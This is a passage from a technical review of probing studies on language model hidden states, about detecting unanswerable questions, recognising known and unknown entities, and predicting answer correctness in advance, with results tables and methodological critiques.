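The direction's main advantage was on new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points for logistic regression but only 7.4 for the direction. This measure does not count false alarms, and a threshold that is too low for a new dataset will flag nearly every question as unanswerable. The advantage is smaller in macro F1, where the published scores, averaged over both models, imply a drop of about 20 points for logistic regression and 12 for the direction.

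MuSiQue was the exception. When Lavi and colleagues tested directions from the other datasets on it, the direction's macro F1 was 8 to 12 points lower than that of logistic regression. The results for Llama suggest that the threshold was mostly to blame:

| Source of direction | Test set | Threshold | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | Original | 80.3% | 14.8% |
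| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Original | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Reset | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | MuSiQue | Original | 77.8% | 23.5% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Original | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Reset | 78.1% | 13.0% |

With the original threshold, the SQuAD direction flagged most MuSiQue questions as unanswerable, whether or not the paragraphs contained the answer, and the MuSiQue direction missed most unanswerable SQuAD questions. Both errors would occur if MuSiQue questions score higher overall, perhaps because their answers are spread over several paragraphs. Resetting the threshold brought the results of both directions close to those of directions computed on the test dataset. Across all dataset pairs and both models, macro F1 was then 2.6 points lower than with the test dataset's own direction.

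The reset used labelled questions from the new dataset. Lavi and colleagues didn't do the same for logistic regression, so its poor transfer may also be partly a threshold problem. This would fit with the results of Kamiński and colleagues, who found that logistic regression transferred fairly well when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The choice of layer could matter too. The classifier follows a method from Slobodkin and colleagues, who used the last layer, while Kamiński and colleagues looked for the layer where their probes worked best.

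In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a difference-of-means direction on Qwen2.5-7B, using SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. The direction judged 82.5% of cases correctly on the dataset it was fitted on and 80.2% on the others. On those other datasets, a small neural network trained to edit the model's hidden states and make the same judgement lost 16.4 points, and an adapter that changed the model's weights lost 22.2. Here too, only the direction got a new threshold for each dataset, which was the median score of unlabelled questions. The median works when exactly half the questions are unanswerable, as they were in this test, but a user would rarely know that share in advance. Threshold shift is a general problem for probes, and these results show that it can make a probe look inaccurate even when its scores rank questions well.

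### What the apparent errors contain

Lavi and colleagues checked 100 of the direction's errors by hand, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions. They attributed only 53 to the direction itself. In 26 cases the dataset's label was wrong, and the other 21 involved odd grammar, a missing document title, or an answer that didn't clearly fit the question.

Most of the wrong labels (18 of 26) came from Natural Questions, probably because the replacement paragraph sometimes contains an answer. One question labeled unanswerable is where in the body the ileum is located. The paragraph describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine, so it was reasonable that the direction scored the question as answerable.

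The researchers inspected only cases where the direction disagreed with the label. Some labels may also be wrong where the two agreed, so we can't conclude that the true error rate is 26% lower. Still, the wrong labels probably limit how well a good probe can score on Natural Questions.

### Questions without a passage

Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on questions that have no passage. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no settled answer, such as those that are subjective or lack scientific consensus. The directions reached F1 scores of 71–79 on SelfAware with a reset threshold, compared with 46–57 without one. On CREPE, a set of online forum questions that rest on false assumptions, their best scores were 59–62, after the reset.

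The SelfAware result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its answerable questions come from trivia-style datasets, while people wrote the unanswerable ones separately, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Kamiński and colleagues found that word frequencies alone separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94. A direction computed from SQuAD 2.0 was not fitted to SelfAware's vocabulary, but it might still respond to the difference in style.

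Vocabulary does not fully explain the performance of probes trained on SelfAware itself. Kamiński and colleagues still measured an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 after removing the part of the hidden state that word frequencies could predict. It is unclear whether the remaining signal is the same one that marks a missing answer in a passage. In all six models, the mean-difference direction for questions nobody can answer was further from the passage and maths directions than those two were from each other, but correcting for the spread within each class removed this gap.

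The evidence for maths problems with a missing quantity also depends on the layer. With one set of layers, one per model, probes transferred between these problems and SQuAD 2.0 with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.94. With a second set, chosen after two more datasets were added, the range was 0.38 to 0.94. This variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have one stable direction for every kind of unanswerable question.

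### Looking for a single answerability feature

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for a general signal. Their features are learned from model activations without answerability labels, so one might represent "this question can be answered" in many settings. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched about 131,000 features at each of two layers of Gemma 2. They used 2,000 SQuAD questions to find the features that best predicted answerability, then fitted a scale and an offset to each.

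At layer 31, the best single features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, and a linear probe on the full hidden state was about 90% accurate. The linear probe has one advantage in this comparison because it fits thousands of weights to SQuAD, while a single feature requires fitting only two numbers.

Results on other datasets varied a lot. Several features and the linear probe worked well on equations such as "n = 17, u = 38, n * t =", where t has no value. A few features matched the linear probe on IDK, a dataset similar to SQuAD, but the features did badly on yes/no questions from BoolQ. Another dataset asks for the age of a famous actor or a person with a made-up name. This is a different kind of test, because the text never gives the age and the answer depends on what the model remembers. The linear probe did badly on this dataset, while a few features did well.

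Heindrich and colleagues found features with more than 80% accuracy on each dataset when they searched that dataset directly, but a search on SQuAD often didn't select those features. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve the best results on the other datasets. The model may represent answerability in several specialised ways, or it may have a general feature that this kind of search misses.

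When the researchers fitted linear probes to ten different samples of SQuAD questions, the probes' weights were similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A good result from one probe on one new dataset may therefore be partly luck.

### A missing answer or the word "unanswerable"?

Lavi and colleagues' direction may partly reflect the word the model is about to write rather than what the passage lacks. Their prompt asks for the word "unanswerable", they read the hidden state just before the reply, and they select the direction that most increases the probability of "un". This explanation is simpler, but it is an inference, because their experiments don't separate the two possibilities. A probe for refusals can similarly succeed by detecting a refusal's opening word.

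The addition test doesn't settle the question. Adding the direction at strength 2 made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At strength −2, abstention fell to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction clearly influences abstention, but we would expect the same result from a direction that simply produced the word "unanswerable".

A related experiment suggests that such directions partly represent declining to answer. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, all without passages. They used pairs with the same template, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. Adding the direction for one cause of abstention also changed how often the model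 abstained for the others, while adding random vectors had no effect. The directions seem to share a component that doesn't depend on the reason for abstaining.

Two of Lavi and colleagues' results count against a purely word-based explanation. First, their method selected middle layers, although it could have chosen late ones. Itai and colleagues mention that other researchers have excluded late layers because directions there can merely reflect output tokens. Second, when told it could abstain, Llama did so on only 41.9% of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, yet the direction flagged 96.1% of them and wrongly flagged 3.3% of answerable ones. So the direction often flags a missing answer when the model answers anyway.

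But a reply can be probable without being the one the model gives. Slobodkin and colleagues looked at several of the most probable replies to each question instead of just the top one. The more replies they considered, the more often they found one that acknowledged the missing answer. A probe might detect this tendency even when it is too weak to change the top reply.

Prompts that never mention abstention provide better evidence. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes worked about as well on these prompts as on prompts that do mention it, with a difference of at most 1.1 F1 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Heindrich and colleagues' linear probes reached 85% to 90% accuracy on SQuAD with a plain request to answer the question. The hidden states therefore carry information about missing answers even when the model has no instruction to say "unanswerable". It is still unclear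 how much of Lavi and colleagues' direction consists of that information.

Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the model to reply "1" if the passage was sufficient and "2" if it wasn't. The direction still transferred, so the word "unanswerable" isn't essential, though the direction could instead reflect the coming "2". The direction was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the model's own choice between the digits. Part of that gap may be due to the threshold, which they adjusted for the direction but not for the logit margin between "1" and "2". Adjusting both the same way would show how much the hidden state reveals beyond the coming digit.

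## Recognising names and questions the model holds facts about

Without a passage to consult, a model can answer a factual question only from what it learned in training. Most such questions are about a named person, place or work, and some names appear many thousands of times in the training data while others never appear. A probe can detect this difference in the hidden state at the name, often before the model has processed the rest of the question. But a model can recognise a name without holding the fact needed to answer the question, which causes many wrong answers.

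### What the model computes at a name

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* builds on earlier research that describes recall in three steps. When a model is prompted for the city where Barack Obama was born, the early layers add attributes of Obama to the hidden state at the last token of his name. Attention heads in the middle layers carry this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers select the requested attribute, Honolulu. The early layers add little for names that are rare in the training data, so familiar and unfamiliar names produce different hidden states.

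In the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", the model's state at "James" can't depend on "born", which comes later. A probe at "James" can measure how familiar the model is with the player, but it would give the same score if the question ended with "drafted".

### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe named KEEN that works this way. It gives one score for a subject as a whole, unlike P(IK), which scores each question. The model gets only the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name. KEEN takes the hidden state at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. It rescales each number to between 0 and 1 across subjects, averages the three states into one vector, and turns a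 weighted sum of the vector's entries into a prediction between 0 and 1, as logistic regression does. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington, so the target for his name was 0.67.

Gottesman and Geva tested KEEN on six models, from GPT2-XL to LLaMA2 13B, using 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. On subjects kept out of KEEN's training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy, compared with only 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This comparison probably overstates KEEN's advantage, because page views are extremely skewed, Pearson correlation measures linear relationships, and the researchers seem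 to have used raw counts.

A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation between subjects unexplained. Some of that variation is noise in the target. If a model would answer half of all possible questions about a subject correctly, its score on five random questions has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

A second version of KEEN predicts the share of claims in a generated biography that the subject's Wikipedia page supports. Its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. The version trained on question answering also worked for biographies, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62, which suggests that KEEN isn't just relying on the question templates.

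Gottesman and Geva also changed the facts a model held by fine-tuning LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and then applied the original probe again. Average accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. On 256 other subjects, accuracy fell but KEEN scores barely changed. They suggest that the facts were still present in the hidden states and the model failed to recall them. If so, KEEN measures how much information a name brings up, which the model may still fail to turn into a right answer.

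KEEN might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't predict whether the model can name the military academy he attended. It also needs a named subject, so it doesn't apply to a question like "How does exercise influence mental health?"

### Features for known and unknown names

KEEN shows that the information is readable, but not whether the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for individual features that mark known and unknown names, then tested what those features do.

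They started with the base versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which have had no training as chat assistants. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete facts about each one, such as a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. The researchers acknowledge that lucky guesses can still put a name in the wrong group.

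Next, they ran sparse autoencoders on the hidden state at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score:

s = (share of known names where the feature is active) − (share of unknown names where it is active)

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They first excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. To find features that work for any kind of name, they then took each remaining feature's lowest score across the four categories and kept the feature whose lowest score was highest. The best features came from the middle layers, and scores in the 2B model levelled off around layer 9 of 26.

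The unknown-name feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film titled "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature responds to the real names. The team repeated the search for these features in Llama 3.1 8B. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown feature was active for 53% of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13% of the titles, respectively. On average, the features clearly separate new songs from familiar ones, but the unknown feature missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models, perhaps because song titles often reuse familiar phrases.

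On ordinary web text, the team found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given to the current token. They checked this because the tokens of a famous name are easier to predict from one another, so the features might only have been marking surprising text.

### Steering a model into refusing or inventing

Ferrando and colleagues then turned to the chat versions, which sometimes decline questions about names they don't recognise. They added a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, scaled to roughly twice the size of the hidden state. Adding the unknown direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known direction slightly reduced refusals. In one case, the model had declined to answer about a non-existent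 player named Wilson Brown, and adding the known direction made it invent an answer.

The model's reply depends heavily on the strength of the unknown direction. The unmodified 2B model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it held no facts about. With the direction at strength 200, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. At 700, it replied with a request for the correct spelling of the name, and above that, its replies contained stray text.

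A push that large takes the hidden state well outside its normal range, so blocking the unknown direction is a more convincing test. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to it, refusals dropped sharply. This suggests the chat model uses the direction when it declines to answer. The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, so chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

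The results were weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown direction increased refusals and removing it reduced them, but adding the known direction did not reduce them. A "known" signal may therefore override a refusal in one model but not in another.

The features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, their output promotes words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction at the name reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known direction increased it for unknown ones.

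To check that this wasn't a general effect of steering, the team compared each direction with ten random autoencoder features, using 100 prompts. The known direction raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown direction lowered it significantly more in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, ten for Llama and only one for Gemma 2 9B, although the 9B model's second-best unknown feature did so in nine. The directions seem to influence both whether the model declines and how much it retrieves. A model steered towards "unknown" may decline partly because it has less information at the point where it starts its answer.

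When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the base model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the logit margin between "Yes" and "No" in the expected directions, though only slightly for unknown names. The model's answers are therefore a poor guide to the familiarity we can read from its hidden states.

### When declining is the default

Researchers at Anthropic found a more detailed version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from interpretable features, then mapped which features raised or lowered the activation of others on individual prompts.

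One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin, an obscure name, plays. When the prompt was plain text without chat markers, the model guessed pickleball. When it was part of a chat, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of the person. In the map, features that are active in any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names also activate this group, and they seem to come on for any name unless something suppresses them.

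When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

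However, turning up the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions needed strengths far above the features' normal activity, so the map probably covers only part of the mechanism. Declining by default also isn't universal, since Kazei found evidence that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default.

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an informal replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that this base model does not decline by default, as we would expect before chat training. Boosting the features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. But those 4,697 features presumably include ones about basketball, so this doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. Removing them damaged the Jordan answer about as much as removing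 the same number of random features. Removing the 106 features shared by three famous people and absent for invented names had hardly any effect. The replication covers only a few prompts, but it doesn't support the idea that Gemma 2 2B has a small, separate recognition circuit.

### A familiar name without the needed fact

If recognising a name permits an answer, the model should make errors when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. The Anthropic researchers found such an error when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For a less famous researcher, these features stayed off and the model declined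 without intervention.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* measures how much this matters for probes. A model that links Obama with Chicago can correctly complete a sentence about where he studied, but can also use that link to give Chicago as his birthplace. To find such errors among answers to 12,293 prompts, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, 16% of errors met this criterion.

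They then tested how well different scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| Score | Errors not associated with the name | Errors associated with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The researchers sorted the errors by how much they depend on the name, so some of this gap was inevitable. It still matters in practice, because page views do nearly as well as the probes on the easy errors, and no score does well on the hard ones. Hard errors also make up a larger share of the errors on famous names, rising from about 1% for the least-viewed subjects to 29% for the most-viewed ones, judging by the published shares.

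Training a model to refuse has the same problem. The team trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions where its wrong answer had no association with the name, and to keep answering the questions it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, but only 28% of those where a familiar association had produced the error. It refused a similar share, 29.5%, of questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers.

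Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared familiarity with factual accuracy in four models from Bielik, a recent Polish family. The prompts asked for one sentence on who or what something was. Each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The table gives the results for athletes, with a linear probe applied at the end of the prompt. An athlete counts as correct only if all five sampled answers passed. The strict grader rejected any answer with an error and failed some that the length limit had cut off, while the lenient grader tolerated omissions.

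| Model size | Probe AUROC, famous or invented | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's hidden states separate famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet the model rarely describes the famous ones correctly. It often identifies the person correctly but adds achievements that never happened.

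Brzezinka also compared famous athletes with obscure real ones, to test whether the probe was just detecting odd-looking invented names. The AUROC was again close to 1. But the probe also separated obscure names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models presumably hold almost no facts about either group. Some of the original signal may therefore come from the form of the names.

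The signal doesn't require a trained probe. Brzezinka also measured how concentrated a layer's activity is. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², and the sum of the squared shares is

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The IPR is 1 when only one neuron is active and 0.25 when four are equally active. The better of the IPR and a related measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in all four categories, although the researcher used the labels to pick the best layer.

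The same approach failed to tell right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes. In the eight comparisons with enough right and wrong answers, probe scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and three were no better than those of a probe fitted to shuffled labels. With only 42 athletes, the test could easily miss a real but modest signal. Ferrando and colleagues did find such a signal in the chat version of an earlier Gemma 2B. A feature at the end of the prompt that also responds to phrases about undisclosed information separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

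The Bielik models made almost no use of familiarity to decide when to decline. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, including obscure and invented ones, contained two refusals and one hedged reply. False recognition also persists in much stronger models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names, though a few of those names may belong to real people. These figures come from the models' replies, so they don't show whether the hidden states would have distinguished invented names from real ones more accurately.

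### Known and unknown questions across languages

Some questions contain only familiar names but still have no answer. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" is an example, because OpenAI released it. Recognising each name isn't enough to detect the false premise, so a probe also needs information about how the named entities are related.

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, built a dataset of questions with true and false premises by rewriting each question so that a false premise became true or a true one became false. They translated the questions from English into seven languages, including Chinese, Thai, Khmer and Lao. A second dataset pairs questions about real and non-existent entities in five languages, and a third contains true and false statements in eight. All three datasets serve as proxies for the knowledge boundary,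 but their labels don't depend on whether the model being studied can answer.

Xiao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the false-premise questions for each layer and language, at the last token of the question, then tested it on the other languages. Transfer was worst in the early layers and best in the middle or upper-middle ones. In layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on Chinese was 91% accurate on Chinese and 25% to 28% accurate on six other languages. In layer 19 of 28, it was 88% accurate on Chinese and 77% to 83% accurate on the other six. Llama 3.1 and larger Qwen models showed broadly the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the models first process questions in language-specific ways, then in a space that the languages share.

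The accuracies are hard to interpret. Many layer 3 scores are close to 25% or 75%, which is what we would see if three-quarters of the test questions had one label and the probes gave nearly every question the same label. This is only an inference from the scores, and the rewritten pairs should have balanced the labels. If it is right, always choosing the common label would be about 75% accurate, barely below the English probe's 79% on Khmer in layer 19. The imbalance would also weaken the finding that Khmer probes transfer unusually well, since in layer 3 they scored 74% to 76% on every language, including Khmer.

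The results on aligning languages are more informative, because they compare methods on the same questions. The simplest method moves every hidden state by the difference between the two languages' averages:

h′ = h + (μ_source − μ_target)

To use an English probe on Thai questions, for example, we subtract the average Thai state and add the average English one. This improved transfer considerably. The second method uses translated pairs to find the matrix W that best maps the target language's states onto the source's, by minimising

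‖X_source − X_target W‖²

where each row of X is the hidden state for one question. With this mapping, probes did nearly as well on other languages as on their own. So much of the difference between languages is a fixed shift, most of the rest is linear, and a probe can use roughly the same signal once we correct for both.

After the mapping, Khmer probes did better on other languages than on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projecting English states into the Khmer space removes irrelevant detail, and the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation did fall from 116 to 87. The model may also understand the Khmer questions less well, which would give their hidden states a weaker signal.

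The team also tested whether the models act on this information. Hinting that the premise might be false raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on false-premise questions in Vietnamese from 20% to 44%. The team takes this as a sign that the model underuses the information in its hidden states. But the test included only false-premise questions, so the hint could also have raised accuracy by making the model doubt every premise.

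Because the labels are the same in every language, these experiments can't detect facts that a model holds in one language and lacks in another. In the forum replication, for example, Gemma 2 2B's top answer for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands was Paris in English (47% probability) but Dubai in Arabic (32%).

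## Predicting before the first word whether an answer will be right

A model can recognize a name and still answer wrongly, so researchers also train probes to predict in-advance correctness, meaning whether the model's answer will be right. P(IK) has the same target, but here only the probe is trained and the model stays frozen. With a good forecast, a system could look up a source or pass the question to a stronger model before generating an answer.

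These probes do fairly well on questions like the ones they learned from. On other kinds of question they range from good to useless.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed difference-of-means directions on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the directions on five other question sets. Three are factual: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won gold in a given Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

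They compared the direction with two other predictors. The first was verbalised confidence, for which they asked the model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer the question. The second was a text-only baseline. They used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and then trained a logistic regression on these embeddings to predict which TriviaQA questions the studied model got right. This baseline uses the studied model's record of right and wrong answers but not its hidden states.

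The table gives the AUROC for the largest model and one of the smallest.

| Questions | Llama 3.3 70B: direction | Text embedding | Stated confidence | Mistral 7B: direction | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
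| Medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

On TriviaQA, the text embeddings predicted correctness better than the direction did for five of the six models, all except Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers replaced the logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which can fit more complicated patterns, the embeddings did better for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. So the best predictor on TriviaQA didn't use the model's hidden states. Some of that gap may be due to the classifier, since Sadeghi and Becker found that a plain mean difference can perform much worse than a fitted direction. A fairer comparison would train the same classifier on the embeddings and on the hidden states.

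On the other factual questions, the direction did better than both other methods in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. The direction's margins were largest on cities and smallest on medals, where it led by less than 0.01 for Mistral 7B. The boosted trees, which did best on TriviaQA, did worse than logistic regression in all 18 combinations. They had probably learned which trivia topics each model is good at, which helps little with questions about cities.

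Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a predictor trained on the text of trivia questions doesn't carry over to other topics. They conclude that the hidden states hold a signal of the model's own competence that is absent from the meaning of the question. This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports, because a predictor trained on the text of city questions might predict well whether the model answers those questions correctly. Ruling that out would take stricter text controls.

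Models' stated confidence was often useless for predicting whether their answers would be right. Llama 3.1 8B's scored between 0.499 and 0.502 on all four factual sets, as it would if the model gave nearly the same percentage every time. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence about arithmetic scored 0.08 higher than the direction, so the method can work for some models and tasks.

### What the trivia direction seems to detect

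The questions with extreme scores suggest that the direction partly measures familiarity. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, while those of the actors Jim Carter and David Keith scored low. One of the wrong answers with a high score was for A. A. Milne, who is also famous. The model was off by one digit, giving his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

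The questions about cities differ in little except the name, and so do those about birth years. A probe that only measured how familiar the name is, as KEEN does, could therefore predict quite well which answers will be right. Medal questions combine a sport, an event and a year, usually without any rare name, and the direction did worse on them. This explanation fits the scores, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't test it.

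They also computed a direction from each dataset and compared the directions. Most of those from the narrow datasets were nearly at right angles to one another. The directions from cities and birth years were more alike, and both were closer to the TriviaQA direction. They infer that some narrow directions capture cues that correlate with correctness in only one dataset. This seems likely, but the angles alone are weak evidence. Kamiński and colleagues found a similar gap between directions for unanswerable questions, and it disappeared once they corrected for the spread within each class.

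Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The researchers counted these replies as wrong. The questions that received them scored lower on the correctness scale than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong, so the direction may partly measure confidence. The low scores could also reflect the upcoming words "I don't know", since the model computes the first token of its reply from the same position. But for three of the six models, the chosen layer was about halfway through the network, which makes this simpler explanation less likely.

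Finding the direction takes little training data. Larger models needed fewer questions, and arithmetic needed the most. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think this efficiency supports the idea that models represent correctness linearly, but it may instead result from the method, which only has to estimate two averages. On GSM8K, the AUROC stayed near chance at every sample size.

A direction that ranks questions well can give bad yes-or-no predictions on a new topic. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions, but its accuracy with the cut-off from TriviaQA was 50%, no better than giving every question the same label. A direction and cut-off computed from city questions reached 77%. Probes for missing answers had the same threshold problem.

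### Why the trivia direction fails on word problems

On GSM8K, the trivia direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models, and neither of the methods compared with it scored above 0.60 for any model. P(IK) was similarly weak when trained only on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and mathematical correctness along different directions. But the trivia direction scored 0.78 to 0.86 on arithmetic, so it doesn't fail on everything involving numbers.

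The prompt may be part of the problem. Its examples show only a final number in a box, with no working, and the models got 11% to 44% of the problems right. By contrast, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.5% of GSM8K by majority vote over five answers. So the trivia direction was predicting whether a model could answer a multi-step problem without writing out the steps, which is an unusual way to use these models.

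The choice of layer also matters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose each model's layer on TriviaQA, which gave layer 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Using layer 32 instead raised that model's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.50 to 0.63. With the best layer for each model, AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, though choosing layers with hindsight inflates these scores.

Directions computed from GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia directions. So the hidden states carry some information about success on word problems that the trivia directions don't capture.

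Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results on maths problems. They trained logistic regression probes on a model's states from the end of the prompt to predict whether its answer would be right, and averaged the AUROC over GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH and AIME 2025. For three Qwen2.5 models, the probes averaged 0.68 to 0.85, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 to 0.73 for question length alone. In one case, length beat the probe by 0.73 to 0.68. The averages are rather noisy because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

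### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A probe trained on maths problems might only detect how hard a problem is for anyone. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues used school competition problems whose difficulty had been rated from students' results. They trained one probe to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model solves each problem.

The probe for human difficulty reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the probe for the model's own success rate. Noisy labels may explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, which made only five attempts at each problem. They are a weaker explanation for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts and still reached only 0.64. However, predictions of the model's own success identified its failures better than the human ratings did, so the states carry some information specific to the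 model.

The forecasts also got worse when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. From its low to its high reasoning setting, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network scored 0.79 at the low setting, 0.67 at medium and 0.76 at high, so some of the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The high setting also provides fewer failures to learn from, since only 8% of its answers are wrong. And a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to make or fix mistakes that can't be predicted from the prompt.

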